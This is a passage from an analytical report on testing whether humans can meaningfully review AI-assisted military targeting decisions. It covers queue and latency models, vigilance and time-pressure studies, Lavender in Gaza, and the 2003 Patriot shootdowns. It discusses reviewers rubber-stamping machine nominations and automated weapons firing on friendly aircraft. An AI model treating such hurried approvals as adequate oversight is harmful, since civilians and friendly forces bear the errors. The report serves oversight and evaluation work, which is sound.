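The spare time comes at the wrong moments. Two trucks may appear within 20 seconds of each other, after which nothing happens for five minutes. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, nominations arrive independently at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and none of them lapses. The length of a review varies exponentially, which means that most reviews are shorter than average and a few are very long. If $\rho$ is the utilization and $S$ the average length of a review, the mean wait before a review starts is

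$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times S = \frac{0.833}{0.167}\times 75 = 375 \text{ seconds}.$$

This is more than four times the decision window. The fraction grows quickly as $\rho$ approaches 1, so small changes at a busy station can have large effects.

| Situation | Utilization | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 40 nominations an hour | 83% | 375 s |
| The same, but every review takes exactly 75 seconds | 83% | 188 s |
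| The same, but nominations arrive in groups of five | 83% | 1,275 s |
| The same, but each review takes 10 seconds longer | 94% | 1,445 s |
| Two reviewers, each with a separate list of 20 an hour | 42% | 54 s |
| Two reviewers sharing one list of 40 an hour | 42% | 16 s |
| One reviewer, 8 nominations an hour | 17% | 15 s |

Sharing a list is better than splitting it, because neither reviewer sits idle while a nomination waits for the other. The 70% limit is a poor guide here because one reviewer would stay just under it at 33 nominations an hour, but the mean wait would still be almost three minutes.

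The model gives long-run averages, but a real shift starts with an empty queue, so the first hour would go better than these averages. More importantly, nominations at this station lapse after 90 seconds, so they can't wait 375 seconds. If the reviewer takes them in order and drops each one when its window closes, about 43% (86 of the 200 in a shift) lapse before the reviewer has finished. Utilization falls to 48% because every lapse removes work. A programme office that looked only at utilization could conclude that the reviewer had time for more.

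Real review times probably vary less than the exponential pattern assumes. Under that pattern, 30% of reviews would take longer than 90 seconds even if no case had to wait. But making every review take exactly 75 seconds barely helps, because about 40% of nominations would still lapse even if the reviewer skipped every case they no longer had time to finish.

Bursts are the harder problem, because targets often move together. If five trucks in a convoy trigger five nominations at once, a reviewer who spends 75 seconds on each will decide one, and the other four will lapse. A second reviewer could decide one more. A single reviewer would have to spend 18 seconds on each to decide all five in the window. Many reviewers will do that, especially if their commander counts lapsed nominations as missed targets, and the log will then show short waits and no lapses. The tester should therefore include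 bursts among the test cases and compare the miss rate during them with the rate in quieter periods.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Designers of unmanned vehicles face a similar problem. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, introduced a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can supervise. Let $NT$ be the neglect time, the time for which a robot can work acceptably without attention, and let $IT$ be the interaction time the person then needs to set it right. The fan-out is

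$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT}+1.$$

If a drone can fly for four minutes unattended and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise five drones, attending to each in turn while the other four fly.

This assumes that each drone gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding a waiting time, $WT$:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1.$$

If the drones wait an average of one minute, the fan-out in the example drops from five to three. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help.

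To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The least automated showed the schedule as a table, and the next showed it as a timeline. The third also predicted busy periods and recommended changes. The most automated armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone did one session with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13.

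Lost awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% with the most automated version and by as much as 67% with the others. People using the version that predicted busy periods became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones and no longer controlled all four effectively.

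With only three people per version, the exact percentages deserve little weight, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from so few. They also counted it as a loss of awareness whenever a drone needed attention and the participant was doing nothing, though some of those participants may have been thinking. The formula treats all vehicles as identical and independent and gives only an upper limit. Still, the experiment points to a delay that the queue calculation leaves out. People take time to notice a new case and to put the last one out of their minds, but the calculation assumes that a free reviewer starts on the next nomination immediately. If this delay is ten seconds per nomination at the review station, the mean wait rises from six minutes to 24, just as it does with the ten-second increase in the table.

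### Long quiet watches

Sending one reviewer eight nominations an hour solves most of the waiting problem, but it leaves the reviewer idle for 50 minutes of every hour. At that rate, a wrong nomination appears about once every two and a half hours, and people are bad at watching for rare events.

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts, and Norman Mackworth studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one per second. Twelve times in each half hour the pointer made a double jump, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later one. Misses stayed low when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when he told them after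 each double jump whether they had caught it.

Such a watch can be hard even when utilization is low. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews reviewed the research in 2008 and concluded that vigilance is hard and stressful work. People who had done little but watch a screen rated their workload as high on the NASA-TLX. Testers who relied on the log alone would therefore miss the strain.

Rarity makes people miss more targets, even when they are busy. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in 100 did. At the review station, one nomination in 20 is wrong, a frequency between those last two. However, the volunteers were looking for tools, not judging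 a machine's proposals.

Later experiments suggest that the misses had several causes. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that rarity mainly shifted people's criterion and left their sensitivity about the same. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in the same year that many of the misses happened because people pressed "no" out of habit, and that most disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections in a test with more complicated pictures, and many of the misses remained. A button that lets reviewers withdraw an approval within the first few seconds would probably prevent some wrong attacks, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who never saw the problem.

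Wolfe's group had more success with short practice sessions in which tools were common and people learned at once whether they were right. Reviewers could do the same in a simulator before each shift. The station also needs a rota in which several people share the queue, take short turns at the screen and do other work in between, such as watching the raw footage to learn what is normal on that road. A 40-minute test can't show whether the rota works, so at least some sessions should be as long as a real watch, with seeded errors near the end.

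### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most widely quoted figure for a wartime review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described software called Lavender that rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as possible targets. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90% correct, and that the army then let officers act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence.

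The "20 seconds" figure comes from one officer, "B.", and covers a single step. In the text archived by the AI Incident Database, he says he spent that long checking that a marked person was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. He says he did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Assessing the expected harm to civilians was a separate step. He also says officers used to check more thoroughly but cut back after finding that the software was usually right.

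More time would not have improved this check much. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. They would all pass a check that the target was male. To catch the error, the officer would have had to ask who was using the phone now.

B. also seems to have had enough time for this step, since ninety checks of 20 seconds take half an hour. Giving each of the 37,000 names 75 seconds would have taken 154 five-hour shifts, or a week's work for 22 people. A real investigation of someone's identity takes far longer, but another officer told Abraham that the army did not want to invest "manpower and time" in junior militants. If these accounts are accurate, the review was short because of policy, and a faster or better-staffed station would not have made it longer.

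The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes the system as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, and denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and require someone to weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians in each case. But Abraham's sources said the army had set a fixed limit of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for junior militants.

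The two sides partly describe different things, since a directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure don't carry out. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts at least partly compatible and says the question is whether anyone vets a target after the machine's initial assessment. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza, whatever their exact role, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

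### Target counts from Iran and Ukraine

Target counts for the American campaign against Iran are public, but review times are not. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that the count rose from about 1,000 on the first day to more than 2,000 in the first week. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that the pace after three weeks was between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a total of 13,000 after a month.

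War on the Rocks divides the first day's 86,400 seconds by 1,000 strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per decision. The division is correct, but it gives the review time only if a single person or team decided every case, one after another, and never slept. If $m$ reviewers each work $h$ hours a day, spend a share $u$ of that time on reviews and receive $n$ nominations between them, the average review lasts

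$$t = \frac{3600\,m\,h\,u}{n} \text{ seconds}.$$

With 1,000 nominations, eight-hour shifts and 70% utilization, ten reviewers could spend three minutes and 22 seconds on each nomination, and 100 reviewers could spend almost 34 minutes. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of nominations, $n$, is public. A count of targets hit doesn't give $n$, because it leaves out the nominations that someone rejected. Staff can also prepare fixed targets such as air bases years in advance, so the first day's list may represent months of work. The school in Minab was on the list after several earlier reviews, so long preparation does not guarantee quality.

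Officials have described the process only in general terms. A Central Command spokesman told Manson that AI did the initial screening so that human analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. In TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, promises that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that targets are legitimate, but he gave no figure either.

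A target count is more useful for working out how many people a given standard of review requires. Checking each of 1,000 targets for 15 minutes takes 250 hours, or 45 reviewers on the same shifts. A force that hit 1,000 targets in a day with ten reviewers can't have met that standard. The calculation matters for plans to save staff. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises did work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war, and NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) mentions an ambition to classify 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour. If those 20 soldiers had to judge all 1,000 objects themselves, each would have 72 seconds per object, without breaks.

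The figures from Ukraine need the same caution. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets and decide which ones deserve scarce munitions. The article warns that at this volume exhausted staff may rubber-stamp what the software finds. That could well happen, but the weekly total alone doesn't make it inevitable. At 75 seconds each, 12,000 reviews take 250 hours, which 15 people could cover if each worked five five-hour shifts a week at 70% utilization. The danger is greater if most detections arrive during a few assaults, or if the same few people also have to direct the drones. The total may also count the same tank several times.

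Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for each one during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents.

To find out how much review a target received in any of these wars, an investigator would need the station's log, showing when each nomination appeared, when a reviewer opened it, what evidence they looked at and when they decided. The log would have to include rejected and lapsed nominations. The investigator would also have to compare the decisions with what was really there, because a reviewer could have spent a long time on the wrong question. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

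## Whether the human can intervene in time

A reviewer with no other cases waiting can still intervene too late. If a family climbs into a truck nominated as a target, the reviewer has to see them, understand what this means, decide to stop the attack and press a button, and the command then has to reach the weapon. Intervention latency is the time from the first sign that something is wrong to the moment the human's action takes effect. The intervention fails if it takes effect after the decision window closes.

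### Timing the five parts of the delay

A tester can split the latency into five parts:

$$L = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{system}}.$$

The times below describe one case at the imaginary station, in which the truck carries a medical emblem that is visible from the start.

| Part | Begins when | Ends when | Source | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
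| Noticing | The emblem appears on the screen | The reviewer's gaze settles on it | Station log, eye tracker | 12 |
| Understanding | The gaze settles | The reviewer says or does something that shows they know what it means | Video with sound, station log | 31 |
| Deciding | The reviewer shows that they know | A hand moves towards the control | Video of the hands | 22 |
| Acting | The hand moves | The station registers the rejection | Video, station log | 5 |
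| System delay | The station registers it | The rejection takes effect | Logs of the station and the weapon | 8 |

The boundary between understanding and deciding is the hardest to find, because many reviewers work in silence. The tester can replay the video the same day and ask the reviewer to stop it at the moment they understood, but people may remember understanding earlier than they actually did. If the boundary is a guess, it's better to report a single time for both.

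The other parts are easier to measure. The tester measures acting time by asking reviewers to press "reject" on a signal, with nothing to judge, and measures system delay by having a program send the command instead of a person. The clocks in the camera, the station and the weapon must be synchronized, since an error of three seconds would spoil the measurement of an eight-second delay.

An alert may help the operator notice sooner, a clearer display may help the operator understand sooner, and a better radio link may shorten the system delay. Each of these does little to shorten the other parts of the time needed to intervene.

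Studies of drivers show that people can act before they have fully returned to a task. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked people in a driving simulator to take over from the automation when they felt ready. Drivers took about two to 26 seconds, and those who had been reading typically took longer than those who had not. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A reviewer who has been doing something else may likewise press a button well before they understand the situation, so some trials should begin while the reviewer is doing another task.

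### Why the average misleads

Suppose every nomination at the station reaches an idle reviewer at once, so that queue waits play no part. The window is 90 seconds and the system delay is eight, which leaves 82 seconds for the person. Decision times usually have a long tail of slow cases. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe them. If the median is 70 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4, the share of cases that run out of time is

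$$P(T>82) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(82/70)}{0.4}\right) \approx 35\%,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations.

The mean human time is 76 seconds, or 84 with the system delay, so the average decision finishes six seconds before the deadline. But in 5% of decisions, the human part alone takes more than about 135 seconds.

When the operator does not respond in time, the default rule determines who bears the consequences. If the rule lets the attack proceed, about 3.5 of the shift's ten wrong attacks go ahead without a completed review. If it stops the attack, the force loses the chance to strike about 66 of its 190 legitimate targets.

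This calculation assumes that wrong nominations take no longer to judge than right ones, which is probably optimistic. Wrong nominations often contain conflicting evidence, which takes time to resolve. If the median review of a wrong nomination took 90 seconds, about six of the ten would run out of time. Evidence that a nomination is wrong may also appear late. When the family gets in 40 seconds into the window, the reviewer has 42 seconds left, and only about 10% of reviews are that short. A reviewer who already knows the scene should be quicker, but a tester has to measure by how much.

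| Change to the station | Share that runs out of time |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| No system delay at all | 26% |
| Half the spread (0.2), same median | 21% |
| Median human time of 50 seconds | 11% |
| Window of 143 seconds | 5% |

The station's log can make interventions look faster than they are. If it drops each case at the deadline, it contains only the decisions that people finished in time, and their mean is a comfortable 58 seconds. In a simulation, the tester should let some cases run past the deadline and record how long they would have taken. If 59 independent interventions all fit in the window, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such interventions will.

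### Measuring what each second buys

Reviewers who see a countdown will hurry. The log will then show fewer late decisions, but more of the decisions may be wrong. A tester can measure this trade-off by giving the same reviewers equally difficult cases under several deadlines and calculating their sensitivity, $d'$, at each one. Psychologists often fit the results with a curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

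$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1-e^{-(t-\delta)/\tau}\right) \quad \text{for } t>\delta.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the sensitivity that reviewers would reach with unlimited time, $\delta$ is the time before the evidence helps them, and $\tau$ sets how quickly they improve after that. The example below uses $\lambda=2.6$, $\delta=10$ seconds and $\tau=30$ seconds, and assumes that reviewers reject 10% of correct nominations at every deadline.

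| Time for the human | $d'$ | Wrong ones rejected | Wrong attacks per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.7 | 29% | 7.1 |
| 40 s | 1.6 | 64% | 3.6 |
| 60 s | 2.1 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 90 s | 2.4 | 87% | 1.3 |
| 120 s | 2.5 | 89% | 1.1 |

Lengthening the review from 20 to 40 seconds prevents 3.5 wrong attacks per shift, while lengthening it from 90 to 120 seconds prevents only 0.2. A commander who wants to shorten the review can see from such a plot how many more wrong attacks to expect.

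The tester has to impose the deadlines. Sorting the decisions from an ordinary session by speed would give a misleading curve. Reviewers finish easy cases quickly and take longer over hard ones, so the slow decisions may be less accurate. However, testing sixty seeded errors at each of five deadlines would take 30 shifts at the station's usual rate, and a smaller program might have to use only three deadlines.

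Military planners tend to focus on time. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, writes that one lesson of recent research is that time is "the most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting. He also wants doctrine to specify the points at which a person must intervene. Unless someone also measures accuracy at those points, a programme can improve its time results just by making people hurry.

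### Experiments on time pressure

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), had participants accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not cancel the harm from the shorter deadline. Giving reviewers a better explanation therefore may not make up for giving them too little time.

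Hurried people also make mistakes without automation. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that time pressure affected performance with and without a decision aid, and that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Testers who compare aided and unaided reviewers therefore need to give both the same deadline.

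*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) reports Rice and Keller's finding that time pressure increased people's overall reliance on automation. At the imaginary station, where most nominations are right, greater reliance could raise overall accuracy while letting more wrong nominations through.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied the deadline and when the AI's advice appeared. Participants worked through logical rules to prescribe medicine to sick aliens, while on-screen timers created time pressure. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before deciding, some saw them only after making a first decision, some received no help, and some got a mixture.

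Swaroop and colleagues ran an experiment with 316 people that compared conditions with timers throughout to conditions without them. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first overrelied on it more often and answered faster than people in the other conditions. The researchers did not find this pattern without timers. One possible reason is anchoring. People start from the AI's answer and adjust as they examine the evidence, and a deadline may make them stop adjusting too soon. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which extra time reduced this anchoring. They also cite Cao and colleagues, who studied advice given after a first decision and found that time pressure could raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and when in the process the pressure began.

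In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people each worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a timer. Once people had worked under time pressure, they largely kept the same habits after the timer was removed. Testing reviewers at 20 seconds and then at 90 could therefore make the 90-second results look worse than they should. Balancing the order of the deadlines helps, but using separate groups for the shortest and longest deadlines is safer.

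In both experiments, people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In the larger experiment, people who relied less on the AI did better with mixed assistance than either unaided people or the AI alone, but people who relied on it heavily did not. Asking heavy users to decide before they see the AI's advice might improve their accuracy, though it would slow them down. This evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of logic puzzles, but it is a good reason to report each reviewer's results separately.

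Salatino and colleagues used a task closer to the military one. Thirty-six cadets and officers in Brussels played drone pilots who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without advice from an AI. They attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified and 2% where it was clearly wrong. In the moral dilemmas, which set a military advantage against harm to civilians or infrastructure, they attacked in 60% of cases.

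Participants also rated their responsibility for each decision from −100 to 100. The average fell from 75 to 69 when they had AI advice, and from 73 to 71 when they had only four seconds. The researchers take the second drop as support for the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance, but the support is weak. People can feel slightly less responsible without deciding differently, and the only significant effect the researchers report on the attack decisions is from the type of case. The paper also doesn't report how many decisions ran out of time, which would be useful to know given the four-second limit.

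### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of the system by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on air defense systems for more than 35 years. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where objects are much easier to mistake for one another.

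At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw it marked as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules for self-defense allowed, and killed both men on board.

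A British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal used by all coalition aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on the threat from Iraq. The remaining factors included the rules of engagement and the routes given to returning aircraft.

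The crew had followed their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In the minute they had, they could launch a missile but could not obtain most of the missing evidence. If they had waited a little longer, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, without any action from the crew. But they had good reason to fear waiting, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been flying at their radar.

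The ministry's summary does not specify the battery's operating mode, but it describes the crew as launching the missile. In the summary, "autonomous operation" means the battery was operating separately from its battalion.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch, but the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names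 the pilot as Nathan White and the Tornado's crew as Kevin Main and David Williams.

Accounts of this second case differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew a jet was there. He thinks they fired at a false track, with no object behind it, and the F/A-18 was in the way. Either account could be right, so it would be prudent to test operators with both aircraft that resemble missiles and false tracks.

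An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because, in its view, there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. To abort, the director would have had to notice an unintended launch, work out its cause, doubt the track and send the command, all while the interceptor was in flight. Even a real ballistic missile leaves little time. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the whole flight of Iraq's Al Samoud at three to four minutes, and a crew has less time than that because the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor must then reach it.

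### Hawley's explanation and its limits

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties that month, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so there was about one error per 20,000 sorties. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, software that is nearly always right can still produce an alarming share of wrong engagements.

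The board judged the missile defense a substantial success because no ballistic missile aimed at a defended area caused any damage. But it found that the largely automatic procedures, which suited heavy missile attacks, were a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced the shootdowns to decisions made years before the war. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Crews practiced fixed drills, and the Army moved people to other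 jobs before they became experts. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

Hawley warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, so he has a personal stake in having been right, but the findings of the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board support much of his account. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the Pentagon buys software. It argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk of such accidents, without denying that people also made errors. The two explanations are compatible, and both mean that a tester who starts with the crew's one-minute decision is looking for the cause late in the process.

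The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This avoids the problem with the order to bring launchers to ready. Training now includes cases like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

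### The comparison with AEGIS

The Navy's AEGIS system can also engage targets without a separate trigger pull for each shot, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that Navy crews write "doctrine statements", which are rules for how the system treats objects with a certain speed, height, position or identification signal. Crews can choose different degrees of automation for different threats, and a key-operated switch blocks all launches.

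AEGIS crews can thus settle many questions before an attack and adapt the rules to their own waters. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied on generic criteria, and Hawley faults Patriot's automatic mode for giving operators few opportunities to influence an engagement. But a comparison of two systems with different missions can't show that the Navy's procedures would have saved the Tornado. The crew of the Vincennes destroyed an airliner even though they had AEGIS and more than three minutes to act.

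In an interview in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre says that people at a Patriot or AEGIS station can reassert control directly and immediately, unlike with weapons that nobody supervises in real time. The distinction is sound but has a limit. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director had a way to stop the engagement but first had to realize that it had begun.

### Deciding beforehand

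If there is too little time for anyone to intervene, people can still decide in advance where a weapon may attack, for how long, and what kinds of target it may engage. For example, a commander could let a base's defenses fire automatically for two hours, over the sea, at fast incoming objects that send no friendly signal.

Such limits reduce the number of chances for a mistake. If $r$ friendly or civilian objects enter the zone per hour, the permission lasts $h$ hours, and the system mistakes each one for a target with probability $q$, the expected number of wrong attacks is

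$$E = r\,h\,q.$$

With ten aircraft an hour over 12 hours and a one in 20,000 chance of a mistake about each, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.006. Limiting the permission to the two hours when an attack is likely cuts this to 0.001. These estimates are only as accurate as the value used for $q$, which can be far higher in a particular situation. A mistake about the Tornado was much more likely than one in 20,000 because its transponder was broken and it was descending towards the battery.

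In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would work with experts and study the system in trials and simulations, then sign a directive setting out what the system may and may not do. Simulations would slow down a fast system so that the commander could work through each of its decisions, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater surveillance vehicle, so that the commander's attention did not drift. The commander would be morally and legally responsible for what followed.

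The argument that this preserves judgment is that people think best when they have time. A commander with a free afternoon and a legal adviser can ask why the criteria include missiles that the enemy does not own, but a crew with one minute cannot. Devitt argues that careful, reflective reasoning has to happen before the fighting because it does not speed up with practice as drills do. She also points out that people feel responsible for results that come long after their actions, as a gardener does at harvest. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that a high degree of automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who had to handle each engagement.

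The opposing case is that the commander judges only a category of targets, so nobody judges the particular object being attacked. The Tornado met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and it would still have met them if a commander had signed off on those criteria a week earlier. The laws of war also require an attack to be called off when it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which a commander who is absent or asleep cannot do. Nor does a directive meet the definition of substantive approval for any single nomination, because the signer never sees the evidence and so cannot refuse when it is bad.

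Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and the conversations beforehand rarely cover what later happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be limited to a small set of functions and will not depart from the agreement. But this helps only if the agreement fits the situation. In a hospital, a relative or doctor can still interpret the patient's wishes when something unexpected happens, while a weapon will carry out the directive as written.

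Much therefore depends on whether someone can list the relevant facts in advance and whether the weapon's sensors can detect them. For a ballistic missile falling towards an empty stretch of sea, speed and trajectory may be nearly enough. For a truck in a village, the relevant facts include who has just climbed in, whether someone is surrendering, and what the attack would achieve at that moment. A directive can exclude the village, but it can't replace the judgment that an attack there would require.

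A tester can check a directive before anyone relies on it. The commander writes the rules, then judges slowed-down cases without seeing what the system would do. The cases should include broken transponders, false tracks and friendly aircraft on unexpected routes. If the rules call for an attack when the commander would hold fire, the directive has taken that decision away from the commander, who can then narrow the rules and try again with new cases. If the rules call for no attacks in 59 independent cases where the commander would hold fire, the tester can be 95% confident that they would wrongly call for an attack in fewer than about 5% of similar cases. That may be tolerable for defending a base already under missile attack, but it would be a poor standard for attacks in a village.

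## Combining the measures into a test that a system can fail

Each measure so far tests one part of an approval. A reviewer may understand the evidence and catch most errors in a quiet room, then let bad attacks through when five nominations arrive together or a superior wants the road clear by noon. Before a force uses a review station, someone has to decide which results would keep it out of service, then apply all the measures to that same system.

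### Five stages

The program below starts with cheap trials, while the design can still be changed, and moves on to expensive ones. The participant numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Participants | Scenarios | Main measures | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive task analysis | At least 14 people who do related work, plus commanders and lawyers | Their own past incidents; a mock-up with a prepared incident | Decision requirements with cues and usual errors | Whether one person can do this job in the time available |
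| Prototype trials | 24 reviewers from the units that will use the station | Recorded cases on competing screens | Sensitivity, understanding, time, workload | Which screen, default and buttons to build |
| Simulator trials | Trained crews, including the commander | Full shifts with seeded errors, bursts, dull hours and pressure to approve | Every line of the scorecard | Whether the system may go into the field |
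| Field exercises | Ordinary crews and an opposing force | Real sensors, radios and weather, with no live warheads | Intervention latency, aborts, whether corrections reach the reviewer | Whether to put it into service, for which targets and at what rate |
| Monitoring in service | Everyone who uses the station | Real nominations; replayed cases away from the weapon | Logs, re-examined approvals, errors caught in replays | Whether to continue, restrict or withdraw it |

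The first stage can show that a design won't work before anyone writes the software. If experienced officers need two minutes with a mock-up just to estimate the harm to civilians, they won't be able to make all four judgments in 90 seconds, however the screen is designed. The developer can then give the reviewer fewer judgments, add a second person or allow more time.

The simulator trials need whole crews because a reviewer working alone has nobody to defer to. The field exercises add problems that the simulator's designers did not think of. The opposing force might load irrigation pipes onto a truck or park beside a clinic, and should get credit for every wrong attack it provokes. Testers should also use the exercises to plant a contradiction in an outlying database, as the Minab case suggests.

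A system that fails goes back to the stage where someone can fix the fault. If reviewers can't find the date of an image, designers should run another prototype trial of the screen. If reviewers find everything but still run out of time, designers should re-examine the job. The repeat trial should use new cases, because the designers and crews will have learned the old ones.

### A scorecard without an average

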